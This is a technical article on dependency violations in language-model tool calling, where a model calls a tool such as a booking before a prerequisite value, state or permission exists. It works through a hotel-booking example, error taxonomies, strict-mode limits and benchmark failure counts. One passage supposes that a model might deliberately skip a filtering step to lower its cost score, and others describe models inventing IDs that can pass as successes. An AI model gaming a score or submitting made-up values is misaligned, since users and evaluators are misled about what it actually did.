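# Dependency violations in language-model tool use: calls made before their required inputs exist

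## How a language model calls tools, and four ways a call can fail

A large language model only generates text, but tool use, also called function calling, lets it act on other software. With tools, it can look up a customer's account, edit a file or book a hotel room. A model that combines many such steps to reach a goal is called an agent. Later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, a booking needs an offer number that only an availability check can supply, and a test run needs the file that an earlier step should have created.

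A dependency violation is a call the model makes while at least one prerequisite is missing. The prerequisite can be a value, a change in the environment or somebody's permission. The call can still name a real tool and fill in every field in the right format, which makes it harder to catch than a call to a tool that doesn't exist or a call with garbled parameters.

### The loop

The developer gives the model a tool list, the complete set of tools it may call. Each tool has a tool schema, a machine-readable description of its name, its parameters, their types and which parameters are required. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the process into five steps. The application sends the model a request and the tool list. The model replies with a tool call, the application executes the matching code, and a second request returns the output to the model. The model then either answers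 the user or makes more calls, which repeats the cycle. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same loop for the Claude models, differing only in format.

A language model calls a tool by writing the tool's name and a set of arguments as structured text. The software around the model, called the harness, extracts them, performs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic puts it. The model receives the tool's schema and the result, but never the tool's code.

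Each new request contains the original messages, the model's calls and the results so far. This growing record is called the trajectory. In the plain version of the loop, it is the model's only source for values that earlier tools returned, so the model has to infer from it which steps are done and which values are available.

### A hotel booking that goes right

Suppose a user, Ana Reis, wants a room for two at the Hotel Miramar in Lisbon from 12 to 14 March. The model has three tools.

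| Tool | Parameters the call must include | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| `search_hotels` | `city` (string) | The name and `hotel_id` of each hotel |
| `check_availability` | `hotel_id`, `check_in`, `check_out` (strings), `guests` (integer) | An `offer_id` and a price |
| `book` | `offer_id`, `guest_name` (strings) | A confirmation number |

In the format that OpenAI uses, the schema for `book` might look like this:

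```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "book",
  "description": "Books the room in an offer from check_availability.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "offer_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The offer number, e.g. OF-10000"
      },
      "guest_name": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["offer_id", "guest_name"],
    "additionalProperties": false
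  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The machine-checkable part requires an `offer_id` and requires it to be a string. Only the free-text description mentions where the string should come from.

A correct run takes three turns, a turn being one output of the model, which may hold several calls.

| Turn | Calls | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_hotels` for Lisbon | Hotel Miramar is H-2841; Miramar Garden is H-2907 |
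| 2 | `check_availability` for H-2841 and, in case it is full, for H-2907 | OF-77310 for the Miramar; OF-58122 for the Miramar Garden |
| 3 | `book` with OF-77310 and the name Ana Reis | A confirmation number |

The links between these tools are value dependencies, where a later call needs data that only an earlier call or the user can supply. The other common kind is a state dependency, where a later call needs the environment to have changed first. For example, a program can run only after some step has created its file. A call can also require permission, so if Reis had asked to approve the price before paying, `book` would have had to wait for that approval too.

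Real requests branch more than this one. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wants a sightseeing tour near the hotel and a taxi an hour after the tour ends. The agent needs the hotel's location to find tours, then the list of tours to pick one that runs on the right day, then that tour's location and end time to order the taxi.

### Several calls in one turn

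The two availability checks can share a turn because neither needs the other's result. `book` can't share that turn because the harness returns no results until the model has finished writing it. If the model writes `book` alongside `check_availability`, it has to fill in `offer_id` before it has an offer. Google's *Function Calling with the Gemini API* uses "parallel function calling" for several calls in a single turn and "compositional function calling" for calls in sequence.

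According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, Claude 4 and later models batch calls by default when a request benefits from it, though developers can turn this off. Developers also decide whether the harness runs the calls in a batch all at once or one after another. Either way, the model receives all the results together in the next message.

Running the batch in order can satisfy a state dependency. If one call writes a script and another in the same turn runs it, the second call works as long as the harness executes them in that order, because the model already knew the file's name. Ordering doesn't fix a value dependency, because the booking call already contains the made-up offer number when the availability check finishes.

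When calls in a batch depend on each other, Anthropic suggests that the harness either run them in sequence and stop at the first failure, or return the error so that the model can reissue the call on its next turn. Both remedies work only if a call returns an error. Anthropic also suggests that developers try to prevent such batches by adding a line to the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, telling the model to batch only independent calls.

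### Four calls that go wrong

The first call, `reserve_room(hotel_id="H-2841")`, fails because no tool on the list has that name. A checker can reject it using the tool list alone. Invented names often resemble real ones. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025), a travel-planning benchmark, cites a call to `Attraction_Finish` where the real tool was `Attraction_Finish_from_Step1_3Steps`. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) calls an invented tool a "ghost tool" and notes that the name often belongs to a related tool from a sibling library.

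The next kind of failure is a bad parameter, as in `check_availability(hotel_id="H-2841", check_in="2027-03-12", guests="two")`. The tool exists, but the call omits `check_out` and gives the number of guests as text where the schema requires an integer. To catch this, the checker needs that tool's schema. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, call this class of mistake "interface misuse" and include malformed JSON and values outside a permitted list. An unlisted tool and a bad parameter are both schema errors, which a program can reject without using any information from earlier in the run.

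Suppose the model searches for hotels and then, without checking availability, writes `book(offer_id="OF-10000", guest_name="Ana Reis")`. The tool is on the list, and both parameters are present and are strings, but the offer doesn't exist. This is a dependency violation, and to catch it a checker needs to know what happened before the call.

It can check that either by searching the trajectory for a tool result or user message that supplied the number, or by querying the live environment to see whether the offer exists. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach for coding agents. Its program extracts the conditions that a call assumes, such as the existence of a file, and tests them with read-only checks before the call runs.

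The two methods can disagree. OF-10000 might be a real offer to another customer, so a lookup would find it and the booking might even go through. This would be a silent violation, meaning that the tool runs the call without an error. A search of the trajectory would catch it, but only if the search doesn't count the tool's schema as a source, since the model received the schema and OF-10000 is the example in it. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a model copying an example ID in this way. A customer-service model wrote a request for the user's ID and, in the same output, called the account lookup with the sample ID from the tool's schema. That lookup failed because no such user existed. Permissions are even harder to check, since a checker has to judge whether the user agreed to something. Kong and colleagues used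 a language model to review the history before each call.

The last bad call is `book(offer_id="OF-58122", guest_name="Ana Reis")`, in the third turn of the run above. The availability check did return this offer, so no prerequisite is missing, but the offer is for the wrong hotel, the Miramar Garden. This is a wrong-value error. Using an outdated value, such as an offer that the model obtained before Reis changed the dates, is also a wrong-value error. To catch the mistake, a checker must know which hotel the user wants and which offer goes with it. In the synthetic tasks of Maekawa and colleagues, the program that generated the task holds the correct value of every variable. In a real booking, a person or a system has to interpret the user's request to determine the correct values.

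Maekawa and colleagues' test software applies these distinctions as four checks in a fixed order: whether the function exists, whether the arguments fit the schema, whether the run has already established the value, and whether the value is correct. It labels each faulty call with the first check the call fails.

The order of the checks affects how errors are counted. If a model calls `book` without an `offer_id` because it has none, the call fails the schema check and never reaches the check for missing values, although the real mistake was booking too early. The error categories in *ToolCritic* (2025), a system for detecting tool-use errors in dialogue, overlap in the same way. A call that comes too soon, which it labels a "premature tool" invocation, can lead to missing arguments, and the system reports only the error it classifies as primary. A tally that allows one label per call can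 therefore count some dependency violations as schema errors.

### The names researchers use

Dependency violations have no settled name. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (2024) uses two labels for the invented booking, "tool timing hallucination" for the wrong call order and "tool content hallucination" for the fabricated number. The table compares the main names by what each covers and how it would apply to the booking with OF-10000.

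| Name | Source | What it covers | The booking with OF-10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccessible call | Qian and colleagues | A call to a tool whose inputs no earlier step has supplied | Counts |
| Value not yet known | Maekawa and colleagues | Use of a variable that neither an earlier call nor the starting inputs have established | Counts |
| Execution failure | Sigdel and Baral | A call that fits the schema but fails on a condition at run time, such as a missing file | Counts only if the booking service rejects it |
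| Hallucinated tool use | Shan and colleagues | A call that assumes something false about the environment or the tool schemas | Counts if no such offer exists |
| Dependency violation, in a narrow sense | Kong and colleagues | A call that needs information or authorization which the model requests from the user in the same output | Does not count, as the model asked the user nothing |

The terms "inaccessible call" and "value not yet known" come closest to the general idea, but both come from artificial worlds where every prerequisite is a piece of data, so state dependencies and permissions never arise. Qian and colleagues also track only which types of data the agent has obtained, and a type remains available once obtained. In the hotel example, they would count the prerequisite as met once the model had any `offer_id`, even one for a different hotel.

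"Execution failure" and "hallucinated tool use" are broader than "dependency violation" in one respect, because they also cover errors involving things that no earlier step would have produced. A misspelt file path, for example, fails at run time even though the model didn't skip a step. Shan and colleagues give the example of code that imports `env` from a module that exports only `Env`. They also include mismatches with the tool schema, which are schema errors. "Execution failure" is too narrow in another respect, because it excludes silent violations, in which the call doesn't fail.

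*CRITICTOOL* (2025) uses "tool hallucination" only for calls to a tool that doesn't exist, so a rate reported under that name may include no dependency violations.

Other labels depend on the order of the calls, regardless of whether a value is missing. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) uses "incorrect tool sequence" when an agent calls a tool that changes something before doing the lookups the task requires. An agent can make this error even when it has every value it needs, for example because the user supplied the order number at the start. The label also applies when an agent uses an equivalent but unapproved lookup tool, even if the calls are in the right order.

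*AgentRobustBench* lists "prerequisite dependency" as a type of failure and includes a case where the agent calls the earlier tool, the tool returns an error, and the agent fails to inspect it. Checking only the order of the calls would miss this failure. In the hotel example, `check_availability` would return an error instead of an offer, and the model would book anyway.

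## Why a schema check cannot detect a missing prerequisite

A program needs a record of what the run has produced so far, and a rule for comparing that record with the call, to determine whether a call to `book` comes too early. Qian and colleagues give both in a few lines of set notation in an appendix to their travel benchmark.

### The subset rule

The agent's state, S, is the set of data types it has obtained. Each tool T requires a set of input types, I(T), and returns a set of output types, O(T). The agent may call T only if

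I(T) ⊆ S,

meaning that every type T requires is already in S. After the call, the state becomes

S′ = S ∪ O(T),

which is the old set plus whatever T returned. A run starts from S₀, which holds what the user's request supplies, and reaches its goal once S contains the type that the task asks for. A dependency violation is then a call to T when I(T) is not a subset of S, and the missing prerequisites are the types that are in I(T) but not in S.

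The three hotel tools look like this in the same notation.

| Tool | I(T), what it requires | O(T), what it returns |
|---|---|---|
| `search_hotels` | city | hotel ID |
| `check_availability` | hotel ID, dates, number of guests | offer ID, price |
| `book` | offer ID, guest name | confirmation number |

Ana Reis's request gives S₀ = {city, dates, number of guests, guest name}. At first, only `search_hotels` passes the test, because `check_availability` lacks a hotel ID and `book` lacks an offer ID. The search adds the hotel ID to S, so `check_availability` passes but `book` still fails. The availability check then adds the offer ID and the price, so `book` passes.

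When a turn contains several calls, the test must use S as it was when the turn began, so `book` fails if it is in turn 2 with `check_availability`. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to run tools in parallel and scores it by the same rule: a call is ready only if every call it strictly depends on has succeeded in an earlier turn. The rule is stricter than necessary for state dependencies, because a harness can satisfy those by running the batch in order.

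The subset rule is a simple case of an idea from STRIPS, a program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of SRI International developed in 1971 to search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. STRIPS describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and its effects, which can make some conditions true and others false. I(T) corresponds to the preconditions and O(T) to the effects, except that under the subset rule nothing ever becomes false. Qian and colleagues justify this by arguing that the model always has the full conversation, so a call never uses up a value. That is reasonable in an artificial world, but a real hotel's offers expire, and representing this requires an effect that makes a condition false. STRIPS conditions can also be of any kind, including "the file exists" or "the user has approved the price", so the same test extends to state and permission.

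Developers still have to write the preconditions down, and in practice a checker tests only the ones they thought to list. That list can always be extended. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, gave the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other, but anyone can think of further requirements. Booking a room likewise requires a working payment service and a card that hasn't expired.

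### The same call, early and late

The call `book(offer_id="OF-77310", guest_name="Ana Reis")` is correct in turn 3, but the identical call would be a dependency violation in turn 1, before any search. A test whose only inputs are the call and the schema must return the same result both times. If it accepts the call, it misses the violation in turn 1, and if it rejects the call, it blocks a legitimate booking in turn 3. A more detailed schema doesn't help as long as it stays the same throughout the run.

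A schema check uses only the call itself, so it cannot determine whether the call's prerequisites are satisfied, which also depends on the history.

A model is unlikely to guess OF-77310, but some calls have no arguments to guess. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already has. For example, if the application knows which order a customer picked from a menu, the refund tool should have no `order_id` parameter, and the application's code should supply the number. The model then writes `submit_refund()`. This is good advice because it prevents the model from inventing an order number. But the call is now the same whether or not the customer has agreed to a refund, and it has no arguments to check against the schema.

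The order of the steps also depends on which other tools exist, and the schema of `book` doesn't list them. Qian and colleagues include composite tools, which run several steps in a single call. If the hotel system had a composite tool that took a city, dates and a number of guests and returned an offer, the model could book in turn 2 without ever receiving a hotel ID, even though the schema of `book` would be the same.

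The execution failures that Sigdel and Baral count also depend on timing. One of their examples is a patch that doesn't apply cleanly. The same patch can apply at one step and fail at a later one, after another edit has changed the lines it was meant to replace.

A program that has S can run the subset test with a simple lookup. A schema validator doesn't have S, and the model has to work it out from the trajectory. A later section covers this state-tracking problem.

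### What strict modes guarantee

A language model normally picks each token, a word or piece of a word, from its whole vocabulary. Constrained decoding, which developers usually switch on with `strict: true`, turns the schema into a grammar and, at each step, rules out tokens that would break that grammar. This prevents the model from writing a call that violates the schema, whereas a validator can only reject such a call after the model has written it.

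Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes two guarantees, that the tool name is always valid and that the input follows the schema. These cover listed tools, declared fields, required fields, types and enumerated values (fixed lists of permitted options). Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists invalid JSON, missing required fields and inconsistent data types among the errors eliminated. These are the schema errors described in the previous section.

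OpenAI offers a similar mode and recommends always enabling it. Its schemas must forbid undeclared fields and mark every declared field as required, so a developer who wants an optional field has to allow the value `null` instead. According to an OpenAI help page, the mode's guarantee covers only supported models and a subset of the schema language. According to the developer guide, a fine-tuned model also loses strict mode for any turn in which it calls several functions.

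Even within those limits, the guarantee covers only the form of the call. Anthropic gives the example of a booking system that needs the number of passengers as an integer. Without strict mode, Claude might write "two" or "2" as text. With strict mode, according to the documentation, the response always contains the integer 2. But if the schema requires only an integer, 3 would also be valid, so the model still has to get the right number from the conversation.

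Strict mode also does not determine whether the model calls a tool. In mistral.rs, a program for running language models, strict mode constrains the arguments only if the model calls the tool, and a separate setting controls whether it must, according to the documentation page *Strict tool calling*. That setting can cause a violation. OpenAI's version lets a developer force the model to call one named function, and forcing `book` in turn 1 would make the model write an offer number before any offer exists.

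Constrained decoding can also turn an omission that a schema check would catch into an invented value that it accepts. A model that has no offer number might otherwise leave out `offer_id`, and the check would reject the call, though it would report a missing field rather than a missing earlier step. Under constrained decoding, a model that has started a `book` call can't finish it without putting some string in `offer_id`. This follows from the mechanism, but how often it happens depends on how often models start `book` calls without an offer number. A developer can give the model an alternative by allowing `null` in the field and having the tool return an error that names the missing step.

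### Kinds of dependency

Some tools are usually called in a certain order even though the later call doesn't require the earlier one. To determine which of 50,011 tools depend on which others, Yue and colleagues had three language models vote on pairs of tools and a fourth break ties. The judges' instructions distinguish a dependency on a value, a dependency on a state, a "soft" ordering and no dependency. The table adds permission, which the scheme does not cover because it relates only one tool to another. The table also adds the examples for soft ordering and permission.

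| Kind | What the later call needs | Example | Is calling early a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | An argument obtainable only from the earlier call's output | Fetching a cocktail recipe by ID needs an ID from the list of cocktails | Yes |
| State | Something the earlier call created or changed | Adding a table to a document needs the document | Yes |
| Soft | Nothing, though the tools often run in this order | Travellers often search for flights before hotels | No |
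| None | Nothing | Current weather and a 16-day forecast both use coordinates from the user | No |
| Permission | The user's agreement | Reis wants to approve the price before `book` | Yes |

Information that only the user can give, such as the name for the booking, is a value dependency with the user as the source. The subset rule can handle it by treating a question to the user as a tool whose output is added to S when the user answers.

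The judges produced about 3.4 million verdicts on pairs of tools, from which Yue and colleagues kept 147,503 dependencies. Of these, 43,087 were value or state dependencies and 104,416 were soft, meaning that they reflected only the usual order of calls. The accuracy of these labels depends on the models that assigned them. If the labels are right, about 70 per cent of the rules in a checker that enforced every dependency would block calls that had everything they needed.

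One tool can also depend on another in one run but not in the next. A search for nearby places needs exact coordinates. If the user gives a street address, an earlier call has to convert it, but if the user gives the coordinates, the search can run immediately. Under the instructions, judges should not infer a dependency just because both tools take the same city or date from the user, but such a value can create a dependency when the user hasn't given it and the other tool must compute it. A fixed map of tools can therefore record typical dependencies, but only the trajectory shows whether a particular call had its inputs.

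### Routes to a violation

The simplest way for a call to lack its input is for the agent to skip the step that produces it. Qian and colleagues describe an agent that searches for candidate destinations and then calls the second filtering tool without ever having called the first, which would have supplied its input. Their benchmark ignores all but one call per turn, so its counts can't include dependent calls made in the same turn.

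When dependent calls do share a turn, the model has every step and may have them in the right order, but it doesn't yet have the result that the later call needs. Yue and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to compress a chain of dependent calls this way because it saves turns, which the section on training discusses further. Reminding such a model of the correct order wouldn't help, because its mistake is failing to wait for the result.

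Acting on an unanswered question is similar, except that the missing result is a person's reply. The customer-service model in the previous section asked for the user's ID and looked up an account in the same output. The question shows that the model had identified the right source for the ID, but it didn't wait for the answer. A model makes the same mistake with permission when it asks Reis to approve the price and calls `book` before Reis replies.

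Dependency violations often involve an invented value, since a model without an offer number has to put something in the field. But a model can violate a state dependency without inventing anything. For example, it may run `report.py` with the correct filename before any step has written the file. A model can also invent a number when the correct offer is already in the trajectory. This is a wrong-value error rather than a dependency violation, because all the inputs exist. A search for made-up values would therefore miss the early `report.py` call and mislabel the invented number as a dependency violation.

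The subset rule also covers the case where the producing call ran in an earlier turn but failed, as long as a value is added to S only when a tool returns it.

### Hard cases

Suppose the model skips the search, guesses the Hotel Miramar's ID, and correctly calls `check_availability` with H-2841. Under the subset rule this is a violation, because no step had put a hotel ID in S. It causes no error, since the tool returns a genuine offer. The test software of Maekawa and colleagues would also count it as a violation, because it checks whether the run has established a value before checking whether the value is correct. One reason to count the call is that the same behaviour could book the wrong hotel next time. However, models know many identifiers from their training, such as LIS for Lisbon's airport, and a model that uses one without looking it up has hardly skipped a step.

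Yue and colleagues reserve the value category for arguments that only the earlier tool's output can supply, such as opaque IDs and tokens. A hotel system's internal number qualifies, but an airport code doesn't because it could come from elsewhere. Coordinates are harder to classify because the judges' instructions list exact coordinates among the values a tool must derive, yet a model may well remember those of a famous building. Qian and colleagues avoid this problem by designing their own data types so that agents couldn't skip steps by guessing.

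If the model passes the hotel ID H-2841 to `book` as the `offer_id`, the right label for the error depends on the history and on how the developer wrote the schema. The schema in the previous section accepts any string, but a stricter one could require the letters OF, a hyphen and five digits, using a pattern such as `^OF-[0-9]{5}$`.

| | `offer_id` can be any string | `offer_id` must match the pattern |
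|---|---|---|
| **The run has no offer yet** | Dependency violation | Dependency violation and schema error |
| **The run has an offer** | Wrong-value error | Wrong-value error and schema error |

The model's mistake is the same within each row. Two benchmarks could therefore report different schema-error rates for identical behaviour only because one has stricter schemas.

Requiring offer numbers to match a pattern lets a schema check catch violations where the model substitutes another kind of identifier, such as H-2841. The check still accepts OF-10000, which has the right form. Combining the pattern with constrained decoding could make violations harder to detect. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* confirms that strict schemas accept simple patterns of this sort. The model then can't write H-2841, which a check after generation would have caught, so if it goes ahead with the call,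 it has to write something that looks like an offer number.

Qian and colleagues assign specific data types to tool inputs, but the example schema in their appendix declares the identifier for a location preference as an ordinary string. The type appears only in the parameter's name and description. Their prompt tells the model to treat such types as available only once a tool has explicitly returned them. The environment uses a record of the run to mark a call invalid when the agent hasn't obtained the required type.

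Permission is even harder to express in a schema. A developer could add a required field, `user_approved`, whose only allowed value is `true`. Under strict mode, every call to `book` would then include `user_approved: true`, whatever Reis had answered. OpenAI advises developers to use enums and argument structure to make invalid states impossible to express. Its example of what to avoid is a light switch with separate `on` and `off` parameters, which lets a model set both. This advice works for contradictions within a single call, but a schema check cannot determine whether Reis approved the price, because that depends on the conversation outside the call.

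The argument from history has one exception, a schema that changes during the run. After each turn, the harness could rewrite `offer_id` as an enumeration of the offers returned so far, and leave `book` off the tool list until there is one. An ordinary schema check would then reject OF-10000, because the harness has copied the relevant part of the history into the schema. But the enumeration would still list OF-58122, the offer for the wrong hotel, and the check would accept a booking that Reis had not approved. A later section covers experiments with interfaces of this kind.

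## Counts from a benchmark that states the order of steps

CostBench, the travel benchmark by Liu, Qian and colleagues, applies the subset rule to every call and counts dependency violations separately from schema errors. Its prompt states the basic order of the steps, so not knowing that order can't explain a call made too early.

### Five steps and fourteen tools

The 381 test tasks cover six parts of a trip, from 29 tasks about choosing a destination to 102 about transport. Each starts with a request that hints at the user's preferences. A user who wants luxury, for example, might say that money is no concern. The agent has to return the ID of the one option that fits.

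The main experiment uses a fixed chain of five steps, shown here for choosing a destination.

| Step | Tool | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Decide_Location_Preference` | A label for the user's combination of preferences |
| 2 | `Search_Location_Candidates` | A list of matching destinations |
| 3 | `Location_Refinement_Step1` | The list after a first filter, for availability |
| 4 | `Location_Refinement_Step2` | The list after a second filter, for seasonal suitability |
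| 5 | `Select_Final_Location` | The ID of the final choice |

Each step needs the output of the one before it. The model can read the preferences and the travel time from the request, but only a tool can supply the rest.

The benchmark also has a combined tool for every run of two or more consecutive steps. For example, `Location_Preference_and_Search` performs steps 1 and 2 in a single call. The settings that Liu, Qian and colleagues published with their code disable the tool that would complete all five steps at once, which leaves 14 tools for each kind of task and 15 routes through the chain. The shortest routes take two calls.

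CostBench includes the combined tools because it mainly measures whether agents find the cheapest route. Each single-step tool has a random cost between 15 and 25 units, and a combined tool costs the sum of its parts, give or take a few tenths of a unit. A complete route therefore costs about 100 units on average, and within a task the cheapest route saves very little. The benchmark draws new costs for each task so models can't memorise the best route.

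The prompt lists the single-step tools in order, with a warning that the order of the filters is fixed. The model is told to write out every possible route, with its total cost, before making a call, and to make only one call per turn. The prompt doesn't show where each combined tool fits into a route, so the model has to work that out from the tool's description, which lists the steps the tool combines.

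### The failure counts

In the table below, the inaccessible calls are the dependency violations. Redundant calls either repeat a step that has already succeeded or come after the agent has reached its goal. They are valid, so the percentage of invalid calls doesn't include them.

| Model | Inaccessible calls | Wrong names or parameters | Invalid calls, % of all calls | Redundant calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
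| Llama-3.1-8B | 347 | 19 | 32.50 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 318 | 1 | 19.96 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 314 | 6 | 21.26 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53 | 0 | 5.04 | 3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 43 | 3 | 4.22 | 2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11 | 1 | 0.91 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 0 | 0.72 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 19 | 1.73 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 2 |
| **Total** | **1,093** | **49** | | **53** |

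The ten models made 1,093 inaccessible calls, about 22 for every call with a wrong name or parameter. Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 made 979 of the inaccessible calls, or 90 per cent. The other seven models made 114 inaccessible calls and 23 calls with a wrong name or parameter. Qwen3-32B made 19 of those 23 and no inaccessible calls.

Of GPT-4o's 319 invalid calls, 318 were dependency violations. The paper's main text could give the impression that they were formatting mistakes, because it describes invalid calls as those with incorrect tool names, incorrect parameter names "and similar errors". Based on the paper's average number of valid calls per task, dependency violations made up about 31 per cent of all calls for Llama-3.1-8B, 21 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 20 per cent for GPT-4o. The same calculation suggests that the paper's figure of 0.01 per cent for GPT-5 is a misprint,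 since its single failure in about 1,026 calls is 0.1 per cent.

These figures count calls rather than tasks. When the environment rejects a call, the model can try again, up to a limit of 20 steps, so one run could contribute several failures. GPT-4o's 318 inaccessible calls could come from most of the 381 tasks or from far fewer. The paper doesn't report how many runs contained at least one inaccessible call.

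CostBench's other scores mostly don't reflect these failures. GPT-4o still returned the right answer in 90 per cent of cases, because a rejected call has no lasting effect in this environment. The scores that compare an agent's route with the cheapest one leave out failed calls, so a run with several violations can still count as a perfect match.

According to the paper's appendix, the completion score leaves out runs that never reach the goal, which would inflate the score of a model that often gets stuck. The published numbers don't quite fit this description. Llama-3.1-8B's score of 63.25 per cent equals 241 out of 381 to two decimal places, which suggests that the calculation included every run. The model averaged only 1.99 valid calls per task, and even the shortest route takes two, so at least one of its runs can't have reached the goal. Unfinished runs may therefore have counted as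 failures, at least for this model.

### One failure of each kind

The paper's examples all come from Qwen3-14B. In the skipped-filter example described earlier, the model called `Decide_Location_Preference`, then `Search_Location_Candidates`, then `Location_Refinement_Step2`, although it had only the unfiltered list from the search. The prompt gave the correct order, and the tool names include the step numbers.

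The example doesn't include the call's arguments. Qwen3-14B may have passed the unfiltered list under the wrong label, confusing two items already in its context, or it may have made up an ID for a list that didn't exist.

The other failure is a schema error in which the model calls an unlisted tool, and the paper gives two versions of the name. In the text, the model calls `Attraction_Finish`, the shortened name quoted earlier, instead of `Attraction_Finish_from_Step1_3Steps`. In the table of examples, it calls `Attraction_Finalize_from_Step1_3Steps`, which changes one word of the full name. Qwen3-14B made only one error of this type in the main experiment, so the text and the table probably describe the same call.

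With the correct tool name, the call might have been a dependency violation instead of a schema error. In another example, Qwen3-14B finishes a shopping task by calling `Shopping_Finish_from_Step1_3Steps` straight after the search, so the "3Steps" must be the first filter, the second filter and the final selection. The "Finish" tool in the attraction task would therefore have needed the unfiltered list. But the model's previous call in that task was `Attraction_Full_Planning_to_Step1`, which had already applied the first filter. According to the prompt, each tool returns only one type of data, so the model apparently never received the unfiltered list.

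### Did the models lose track of their progress?

Liu, Qian and colleagues attribute wrong names to poor grounding in the tool schema and weak adherence to the list of tools in the prompt. They attribute inaccessible calls to a failure to reason about dependencies, and suggest that models struggle to keep a consistent record of intermediate results or to work out which calls that record allows. They group inaccessible calls, wrong names and redundant calls under one underlying limitation, "insufficient progress awareness".

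This explanation fits the skipped filter well, since the model had the order of the steps and still called a tool whose input it lacked. It is less convincing for all the failures. If a single weakness caused both inaccessible and redundant calls, models that made many of one should tend to make many of the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o did, but Llama-3.1-8B made 347 inaccessible calls and no redundant ones, and GPT-5 made one inaccessible call and 11 redundant ones. However, Llama-3.1-8B completed fewer steps per task than any other model, so it had fewer successes to repeat.

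Qwen3-32B apparently tracked which inputs it had but got names or parameters wrong 19 times, whereas the smaller Qwen3-14B did so once and made 11 inaccessible calls. The models may really differ, but the totals are also consistent with Qwen3-32B repeating the same mistake in one or two runs.

Model size doesn't explain the pattern either. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are about the same size, but the first made six inaccessible calls and the second made 347. The number of opportunities doesn't explain the gap, since both usually took short routes and averaged about two valid calls per task. Reasoning before acting is a more plausible factor. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are built to work through a problem at length before they respond, unlike GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Liu, Qian and colleagues found that models which wrote out more of the possible routes tended to choose cheaper ones, but they didn't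 check whether those models also made fewer inaccessible calls.

Two features of the benchmark itself could also produce inaccessible calls, though nobody has tested either explanation on CostBench.

The first is the tool names, which are long and similar. The shopping example shows that "From Step1" means starting with step 1, but it could also be read as continuing after step 1. A model that read it that way after finishing step 1 would choose the wrong tool even if it had tracked its progress correctly. This may have happened with the attraction call. Renaming the tools and rerunning the tasks would show how many of the failures come from the names.

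The second is pressure to save money. The prompt tells the model that cost matters most and that its score depends only on the total. Comparing the permitted routes carefully saves a few tenths of a unit, while leaving out a filter appears to save 15 to 25 units. A model could therefore skip a step deliberately, in case the next tool accepts the unfiltered list. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same prompt and almost never made such a call, so the pressure can't be enough on its own. It might still affect models that check their plans less carefully. Running the same tasks without the cost instructions would test this.

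### Newer models

Liu, Qian and colleagues published CostBench at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, but the ten models in the table date from 2024 and 2025. The closest newer results come from *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark by some of the same researchers. It tested ten models on 327 retail tasks, such as tracing a delivery back to the account that paid for it. The agent has to search for its tools in a library of 185 working tools and 925 unreliable variants. The prompt doesn't state the order of the steps, and every task takes at least five calls.

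Gemini 3.1 Pro made invalid calls 0.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 6.3 per cent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.4 Mini 51.7 per cent. These rates include dependency violations, but also calls that the environment couldn't parse, calls to tools the agent hadn't yet retrieved and calls with the wrong argument names. Liu, Lin and colleagues don't break the rates down by type of error.

Four older models appear in both benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 32.5 to 18.0 per cent, while the rates of the three Qwen3 models rose from 0.7–1.7 per cent to 3.9–10.1 per cent. A model's rate on one benchmark therefore does not reliably predict its rate on another.

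Liu, Lin and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B 185 tasks that needed only one tool call each. None of its calls were invalid, compared with 6.1 per cent on the full tasks, so the model can evidently write a well-formed call in this environment. But the one-step tasks supplied every input in the request, so the model could not call a tool too early. The comparison therefore can't show whether the invalid calls on the full tasks came from losing track of inputs or from other difficulties of a long task.

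One GPT-5.4 failure shows how strict this kind of checking can be. The model needed to find out how a customer had paid for an order. It looked up the customer's default payment method, received the ID `pm_9001`, and passed it to a tool that returns the type of a payment method. The environment rejected the call because the tool required the payment method used for the order, not the customer's default. GPT-5.4 repeated the call, then tried the ID in another tool, and the run ended after too many invalid calls. Liu, Lin and colleagues class this as a "format error", although the format was fine and the problem was a missing prerequisite.

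Using the default method was a guess, since customers don't always pay with their default card. Other published runs involving the same order show that the guess was correct, as the order's payment method was also `pm_9001`. A system that checked only the ID would have accepted the call and returned the right answer, "credit_card". The mistake would then have been a silent violation, and the run could have counted as a success.

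## Counts from benchmarks that leave the order to be inferred

CostBench's prompt lists the steps in order, but ordinary tool lists rarely do. An agent then has to work out which tools need the output of others from their names, parameters and descriptions. FuncBenchGen, test software by Maekawa and colleagues, isolates that problem by removing most of these clues.

### Functions with meaningless names

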